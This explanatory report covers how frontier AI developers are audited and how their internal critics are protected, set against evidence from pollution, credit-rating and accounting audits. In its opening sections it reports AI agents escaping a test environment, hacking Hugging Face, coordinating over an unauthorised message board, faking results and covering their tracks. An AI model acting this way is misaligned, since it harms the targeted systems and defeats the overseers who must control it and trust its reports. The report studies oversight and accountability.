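# Third-party auditing of AI developers and protection of internal critics

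## What outside auditors and internal critics can reveal about an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make public claims about safety, for instance that a new model gives little help to someone planning a cyberattack, or that staff would notice if it began to misbehave. Most of the evidence for or against such claims stays inside the company, in training records, internal test results, logs of what the models did and notes of who approved a release. Outsiders learn about it mainly through third-party auditors and internal critics. Third-party auditors work for another organisation and see what the developer agrees to show them. Internal critics are current or former workers who saw the evidence through their jobs and object to something in it. An auditor who reports a problem may lose a fee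 or permission to return, and a worker who does so may lose a job, shares in the company or their reputation.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places where they should not have been. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its outside testing partners had seen models go beyond the limits of their tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI later pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four outside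 organisations on 16 November, the same day that California sued it.

No court has ruled on the allegations in California's suit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the company misled the public while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. It is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has faced. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according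 to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* warns against reading them as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the figure holds up, a state investigation revealed losses of control that months of outside research and public criticism had not.

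### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of AI auditing. It defines an auditor as someone who verifies a company's specific claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluates the company against a standard, which may be its own safety policy, a law or the industry's best practice. Both jobs require deep access to non-public information. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, so the paper is partly a description of what their profession would like to become. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and that most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer.

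A developer's own testing does not count as third-party auditing, however careful it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams typically assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors may then check the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that if testing is left to the company, its staff may fail to foresee how their own system could do harm, and managers who want to release a product on time can press a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early.

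People most often confuse auditing with outside model evaluation. An evaluator tests what a particular model can do or tends to do, and need not look at how the company runs itself. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. OpenAI's idea of outside scrutiny has centred on such evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook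 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses nearly the same terms, and neither definition mentions the company's conduct.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do most of the auditing, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power of oversight. They propose that private auditors do the work while public authorities accredit them, set the rules on independence and punish negligence. They concede that private audits could become merely for show without this public backing.

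Other outsiders besides METR and the government institutes examine frontier models. Apollo Research (2024) describes itself as an evaluation organisation concerned with deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. In its work for OpenAI, the research laboratory Transluce examines the quality of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. AVERI, the institute of the paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, studies how audits should work.

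### How much an audit can prove

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make the difference clear. The levels depend partly on how much of a model the auditor can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model.

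| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to versions of one system, a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign that this system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
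| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure this time | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
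| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

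Besides time and money, another reason for wanting the higher levels is that an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier model runs on internal servers. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the test. Components that are safe individually may do harm together. The public service may be well guarded while the model files are not, so a thief could copy the files and run the model without any safeguards. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents came out of an internal test environment, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed them.

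A more serious limit is that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 depend on the company's honesty. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively lying. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes, sloppiness and flattering selections of results, but they will probably not catch a developer that sets out to deceive. No higher level was available when the paper was written. To discover deliberate deception, outsiders need an insider with direct knowledge of it.

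### Critics, whistleblowers and leakers

"Internal critic" is the broadest term for such a person, covering anyone who works or worked for the developer and objects to its conduct, whether to a manager, to an authority or in public. The critic need not reveal a secret. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports that in 2025 Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and nine other former workers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to move control from a charity to a business. The plan was already public, and they objected because they thought it was wrong.

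A whistleblower discloses information about suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Bonta's office has invited anyone with information relevant to its case to come forward. An engineer who sent the office logs of an escape that OpenAI had never reported would be a whistleblower.

A leaker passes on confidential material without permission, whatever the motive. An engineer who showed a friend at a rival company the design of an unreleased model would be a leaker but not a whistleblower. An engineer who gives those escape logs to a newspaper is harder to classify. The company will call it leaking, while the engineer will call it whistleblowing. The distinction can matter a great deal, because legal protection depends on what the disclosure contains, what the person believed and who received it.

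### What each can see that the other misses

Auditors' main strength is that they can investigate systematically. They can run the same test on many versions of a model, pick logs at random, or repeat an internal experiment to check the published result. They can also compare companies using non-public information that no employee of one company could gather. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR obtained such information and access to the most capable internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, with some agents faking results or covering their tracks.

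METR's next large investigation shows that skilled auditors with a narrow brief can answer their assigned question very well without learning that there was a better one to ask. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their 91-page account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was the most thorough at the time and describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. But OpenAI set the terms and confined the inquiry to the single week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of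 the analysis to AI models, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

An employee is more likely than an outside auditor to know which questions to ask. Someone who sat in the meetings knows which test the team dropped, who objected before a release and whether anyone follows the written procedure when a deadline is close. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access when the company had already promised them far more. An audit's published results may not reveal such bargaining.

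An employee usually sees only one part of a large company. A critic may misremember or hold a grudge, and after leaving can't repeat an experiment to prove the point. Employees and auditors are therefore more useful together, because employees can tell auditors where to look and auditors can check whether what they say is true. In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors at AAL-2 interview staff across departments to learn how people really make decisions, and AAL-4 includes bounties for workers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

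Under the arrangement that began in November, however, OpenAI selects the staff members Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some rule of this kind is defensible because it keeps hearsay out of a public report, and OpenAI says its procedures balance access against security and confidentiality. But the rule also means that an employee's account of something undocumented may never reach the public. Apollo did secure the right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the agreement letting it explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

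### Four questions for every arrangement

Arrangements for auditing a developer, or for hearing from its staff, differ in many details. Four questions bring out the differences that decide whether bad news gets through:

1. **Who appoints the auditor?** A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid a strict one, and a company that chooses the interviewees can avoid a talkative one.
2. **Who pays?** A fee that stays the same whatever the result removes the crudest pressure. An auditor may still hope for the next contract, or for permission to come back.
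3. **Who receives the report?** Goodfire's findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator or a board with the full text could act on things that the public never reads.
4. **Who can punish the reporter?** A developer can shut out an auditor or dismiss a worker. What matters is whether anyone has the power to stop it, or to make it pay afterwards.

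## How being paid by the audited company affects an auditor's report

In most industries, the company being audited chooses the outside auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement called client-paid auditing. Publicly traded American companies, for example, must by law have outside auditors examine their accounts, and they hire those auditors at their own expense. Companies obtain credit ratings, food safety certificates and checks on carbon offsets in much the same way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly.

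The argument against having companies pay their own auditors is that an auditor gains by pleasing the client and risks little, so reports will tend to favor the client. The client chooses the auditor, so it can avoid anyone known to be strict, and it decides whether the auditor gets the next contract. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, pointed out that companies hire, pay and even fire their auditors, although the auditors are supposed to represent other people, such as shareholders. The argument also assumes that false reassurance rarely comes to light. A client won't complain about an undeserved clean report, and the people who rely on the report can't see the evidence behind it. If something goes wrong years later, the auditor can often say that the problem was new or that the client hid it.

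Any of these premises can fail. A company that wants to find its own faults would keep a strict auditor. If a bridge collapses within a month of passing inspection, the inspector's mistake becomes public. So if the argument is right, auditors should be more biased in some markets than in others, which researchers can test.

### When it pays to shade a report

To shade a report is to make it more favourable than the evidence warrants, by softening a finding, leaving it out or inventing a result. For an auditor who cares only about money, shading pays when

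Δq × V > p × L

Here Δq is the fall in the probability of renewal after an adverse report, and V is the value of the future work. Their product is the average amount the auditor loses by reporting honestly. The probability that someone catches a false report is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages and other clients.

Suppose, for illustration, that an adverse report would cut an auditor's chance of contract renewal by 40 percentage points, and that the future work is worth $3 million. Softening the report is then worth $1.2 million to the auditor on average. If the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose $10 million if caught, the expected loss is only $0.5 million.

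| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Gain from shading (Δq × V) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | 0.4 × $3m = $1.2m | 0.05 × $10m = $0.5m | Yes |
| Random assignment of auditors | 0 × $3m = $0 | 0.05 × $10m = $0.5m | No |
| Client chooses and pays, with back-checks | 0.4 × $3m = $1.2m | 0.2 × $10m = $2m | No |
| No fee, but access worth $3m to the auditor | 0.4 × $3m = $1.2m | 0.05 × $10m = $0.5m | Yes |

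Random assignment lowers the left side of the inequality. If a regulator draws the auditor's name by lot every time, a harsh report doesn't affect the auditor's chance of being sent back, so Δq is zero. Back-checks, which are second, independent inspections of a sample of the auditor's findings, raise the right side by increasing the chance of being caught, to 20% in the example. Anything above 12% would be enough, so the regulator need not repeat most of the work. Heavier penalties could also work in theory, but with a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $24 million, which may be more than a small auditor has to lose.

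A fixed fee changes neither side of the inequality, because V is the value of the *next* contract.

An auditor who takes no fee can face the same temptation. V is then the value of continued access. If a nonprofit would give up as much as $3 million of its budget to keep studying unreleased models, its V is $3 million, the same as for a firm expecting $3 million in fees.

### Falsification, unconscious bias, shopping and access

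The inequality describes deliberate falsification best, because it assumes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. For example, the waste disposal company Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide accurate accounting data from the public. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, recount this case but think that most auditors who go wrong do so through "moral seduction", in which the pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that the auditor never notices them. Such auditors feel that each decision was justified and that their critics are ignorant or malicious. If Moore and colleagues are right, an auditor's sincere assurance of independence is very weak evidence of it.

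Some experimental evidence suggests that auditors judge a company's accounts more favorably when the company hires them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

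Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the other hand, the participants had no real client or fee to protect. They also had reason to be on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

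In later experiments, Moore and colleagues asked volunteers to advise one side in the sale of an imaginary company and then to estimate its value privately. The volunteers earned extra money if their private estimate came close to that of impartial experts. Their estimates still favoured the side they had advised, which suggests they had come to believe their own advice. Heavier penalties may therefore not solve the problem, because auditors who see nothing false in their reports have no reason to fear being caught.

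Companies that shop for a lenient auditor can distort the public record even if every auditor is honest and unbiased. If ten honest auditors differ in how much evidence they demand before calling a product safe, a company that can choose freely will pick the least demanding. The strict auditors lose business, and most of the reports that the public sees come from the lenient ones. Over time, the other auditors learn that a reputation for leniency brings in work. Assigning auditors to companies at random can prevent this, but a professional code of ethics can't, since nobody has broken it.

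Access dependence is an auditor's need for the developer's permission to come back. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove this dependence if the developer still decided which auditors get access. A California legislator says AI evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them return, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

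### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that auditors respond to how they are appointed and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants choose and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report their readings.

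Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants both told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator had so little faith in the reports that it barely reviewed them.

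Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of these, selected at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old rules as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
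- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

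Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the control plants to see how honest the old system was. Auditors had reported 7% of the control plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings in the control group's audits falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

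The new rules cut that false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end it. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of plants.

Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new ones. So the difference can't be explained by the new rules attracting more honest auditors. Extra income can't explain it either, since a richer firm would have had more to spend on all its audits.

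Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

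This experiment doesn't prove that central payment works on its own. The sample was too small to test the parts of the reform separately, so every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, and central payment may have contributed a lot or very little. In terms of the inequality, random assignment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, back-checks raised the chance of being caught, and accuracy pay rewarded telling the truth.

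Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts of the reform would have worked alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money and keep inventing numbers, or accept a side payment from the plant. Random assignment would also have helped little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking measurements.

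The evidence on accuracy pay and back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began, while reports in the control group stayed flat. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at one of their control plants became more accurate at control plants. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so other explanations are possible, and neither concerns who pays the auditor.

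The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Who pays for a bond rating

American bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, as Jiang and colleagues explain in a summary of their research from 2011. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

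*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower when only Moody's charged issuers. Once both agencies did, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had a stronger motive to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or the issuer's credit was weaker. This is what one would expect if payment influenced the ratings.

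But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes at Moody's and S&P and found that after the agencies began to charge issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, possibly because a company tells more to an agency it has hired. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 or too generous afterwards. Moody's ratings can't show which, because issuers were paying for those too. The safest conclusion is that S&P's ratings moved in issuers' favour after issuers began paying for them.

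Competition can add to the pressure. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that bond ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. An issuer with more agencies to choose from is more likely to find one that will give it the rating it wants.

### Why a fixed fee did not keep garages honest

New York's vehicle emissions tests offer much more data on what happens when clients can shop around. The state licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry out the tests, and car owners choose which one to use. The state also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Their main incentive is the later repair work, which came to more than $2,200 a year for one popular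 model. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the area. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. This effect is larger than it sounds, because only 7% of cars failed. On their simplest estimate, which was slightly lower, one more competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

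Garages with many competitors nearby might pass more cars for reasons other than leniency, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should make no difference. Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of competitors nearby. Competition also had little effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, which are subject to a stricter rule that makes it harder for a mechanic to fake a pass by erasing fault codes.

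New garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition far more strongly than established ones. But new garages with no competitor nearby were stricter than other garages. New garages seem to have been no less honest to begin with, but gave way when customers could go elsewhere.

Nobody retested the 28 million cars, so the evidence of cheating is indirect. Garages also chose where to open. The study measures the effect of competition, not of payment, because the car's owner chose and paid the tester in every case. Still, a fee fixed by law did not keep the testers honest, because they could earn much more from the customer later. The state also policed them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every facility, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

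### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that an auditor has too much to lose. A report from a firm that nobody trusts is worthless to the client, and investors who lose money may sue. In the inequality, L is then so large that even a small chance of being caught is enough to deter. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the argument that rating agencies depend so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. The American accountants' professional body also points to its code of ethics, which requires members to be free of conflicts of interest and to serve the public.

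The best-known evidence on this side is a 2002 study of financially distressed American companies by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can stay in business must say so in a going-concern opinion. Clients dread these opinions because they alarm lenders and suppliers. DeFond and his co-authors tested whether auditors were less willing to issue one to a client that also paid them for consulting and other services. They found no significant link with either those payments or the audit fee, and concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed what they stood to gain by giving in to clients.

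This finding is good evidence against the view that auditors become more biased with every extra dollar from a client. It is weaker evidence that client-paid auditors are unbiased, because clients had hired and paid every auditor in the study. If all of them favoured their clients equally, comparing high fees with low fees would not reveal the bias.

A going-concern opinion is also unusually easy to check. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor raised no doubts, everybody can see that the auditor missed something. Bankruptcy serves as a back-check, so the inequality itself would predict fairly honest reports here.

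Arthur Andersen is the most famous counterexample. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, so it had a lot to lose. Besides Waste Management, it audited the energy company Enron, which lowered the profits it had already reported by $650 million and then went bankrupt. Another client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, later lowered its reported profits by $9 billion. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron affair, and the firm shut down its auditing business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

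Andersen's collapse shows that a loss of reputation can destroy an auditor, but that danger didn't prevent repeated failures at one of the most prominent firms in the profession. One reason may be that the failures took years to surface. Another is that the person who makes the decision often doesn't bear most of the loss. A partner whose career depends on one big client has much to gain by keeping it, while a scandal can ruin thousands of colleagues who never worked on the account. Another auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had to settle fraud charges over its audit of the conglomerate Tyco.

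Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which among other things limited the extra services auditors may sell to companies they audit. More than a decade later, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* said these limits seemed to be working. Moore and colleagues were more critical in 2006, objecting that the law still allowed auditors to sell tax services to their clients. It also required the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years but let the same firm keep the client indefinitely.

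Another scholar, Nelson, replied to their article, arguing that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its profits.

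Nelson had a point about the data. There is no experiment like Gujarat's for company accounts, and we can't tell from the scandals how many ordinary audits are biased. But the available evidence suggests that concern for their reputation does most to keep auditors honest when a bad report is exposed quickly and the blame is clear, and much less when mistakes stay hidden for years.

### What carries over to AI

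None of these studies is about AI, and the back-check would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy in AI auditing. An engineer could return to the same chimney within days, measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, and compare the result with the auditor's number and a legal limit.

AI auditors have no agreed measurement of this kind. Two competent teams testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack may give it different tasks, tools and amounts of time. If they reach different answers, it may be impossible to say that either was wrong. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. Many of the most important conclusions, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough, are matters of judgement.

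This keeps the chance of catching a bad report low and makes it easy for unconscious bias to affect the report. Moore and colleagues deliberately gave their auditors cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer, and much of AI auditing routinely involves similar ambiguity.

A second team could check some of an auditor's work by repeating a recorded test on a preserved copy of the same model, or by recounting the incidents in a sample of the same logs. This would expose an auditor who had made up results, but would do little about one who had chosen easy tests or asked narrow questions, which is probably the more likely problem. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has suggested that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

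For a finding that an audit was inadequate to have consequences, someone would have to decide what counts as adequate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked a group of experts whether the state should set a standard. Without one, it is hard to show that an auditor's work fell short, so an auditor caught doing poor work loses little.

Auditors of frontier AI also have unusually strong reasons to stay on good terms with their clients, because there are only a few frontier developers. An accounting firm that loses one client has many others, but an auditor specialising in the most capable models could lose a large part of its possible work by quarrelling with one developer.

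Random assignment would help, provided there were enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the sample in the first year and 34 in the second, and pollution sampling is a standard skill. Changing auditors often would be wasteful where each one needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for more than a year may be better in complicated settings, such as financial auditing.

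Licensing many new auditors and letting developers choose among them might ease the shortage, but it could also make audits more lenient. When more garages in New York offered testing, customers had more chances to find a lenient one, and the new garages were the most willing to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may do more to keep auditors honest when there are few of them, but they add that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

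Even honest reports may change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when accurate readings began to reach a regulator that could have their electricity cut off. An AI developer has less reason to respond to a critical audit if the people who read it have no comparable power.

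## Auditors who answer to a regulator or a funder

Different parties can choose an auditor, pay for the audit and control who reads the report. The Gujarat experiment took both the choice of auditor and payment away from the polluting plants. Lawmakers in other sectors have divided the three powers in many ways, often after a scandal, and have usually left the audited company with at least one of them.

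### American company accounts

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American companies still pay their own auditors, but the managers whose figures the auditor checks no longer choose who is hired. An audit committee of directors who hold no management job must appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work, and the auditor reports to it directly. A finance director can no longer fire an auditor for refusing to approve a dubious profit. But the committee's members are still company directors, and they too may prefer to avoid an embarrassing report. The Act also requires audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each company's audit. A new partner has no past decisions to defend, but has the same reason as the old one to keep the client.

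The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the audit firms. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget.

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if it has at least 100 public clients, and at least once every three years if it has fewer (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). Inspectors check a sample of the firm's audits for cases where the auditor signed off the accounts without enough evidence. In the latest round, they examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection, which no other American regulator with inspection powers has to do.

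In these inspections, the inspector checks the auditor's working papers to see whether the auditor did what professional standards require, and doesn't have to work out the company's true profit. The same method could therefore work in a field where nobody can measure the right answer, provided the field has standards for the auditor's work. But an auditor can produce excellent paperwork and still miss a fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and may overlook systemic problems.

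Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and to 8% for 2025, in reports published in August 2026. The journalists Ho and Flook put the latest rates at 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. EY's rate had been 37% two years earlier. These percentages don't measure how common bad audits are in general, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones.

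The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, takes the decline as a sign that firms are fixing problems found in earlier inspections. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the inspectors, or the people above them, may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and the author checked.

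The reports' dates also look odd. The previous year's four reports all carried the same date, but this time two were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the PCAOB's board and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The author thinks some firms may have used these challenges to get findings deleted.

He admits that this is speculation based on speculation. The odds rule out luck but not real improvement, and 8% is less surprising compared with 12% in 2020 than with 20% in 2024. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. A client's audit committee could learn more, since its auditor is free to show it the draft.

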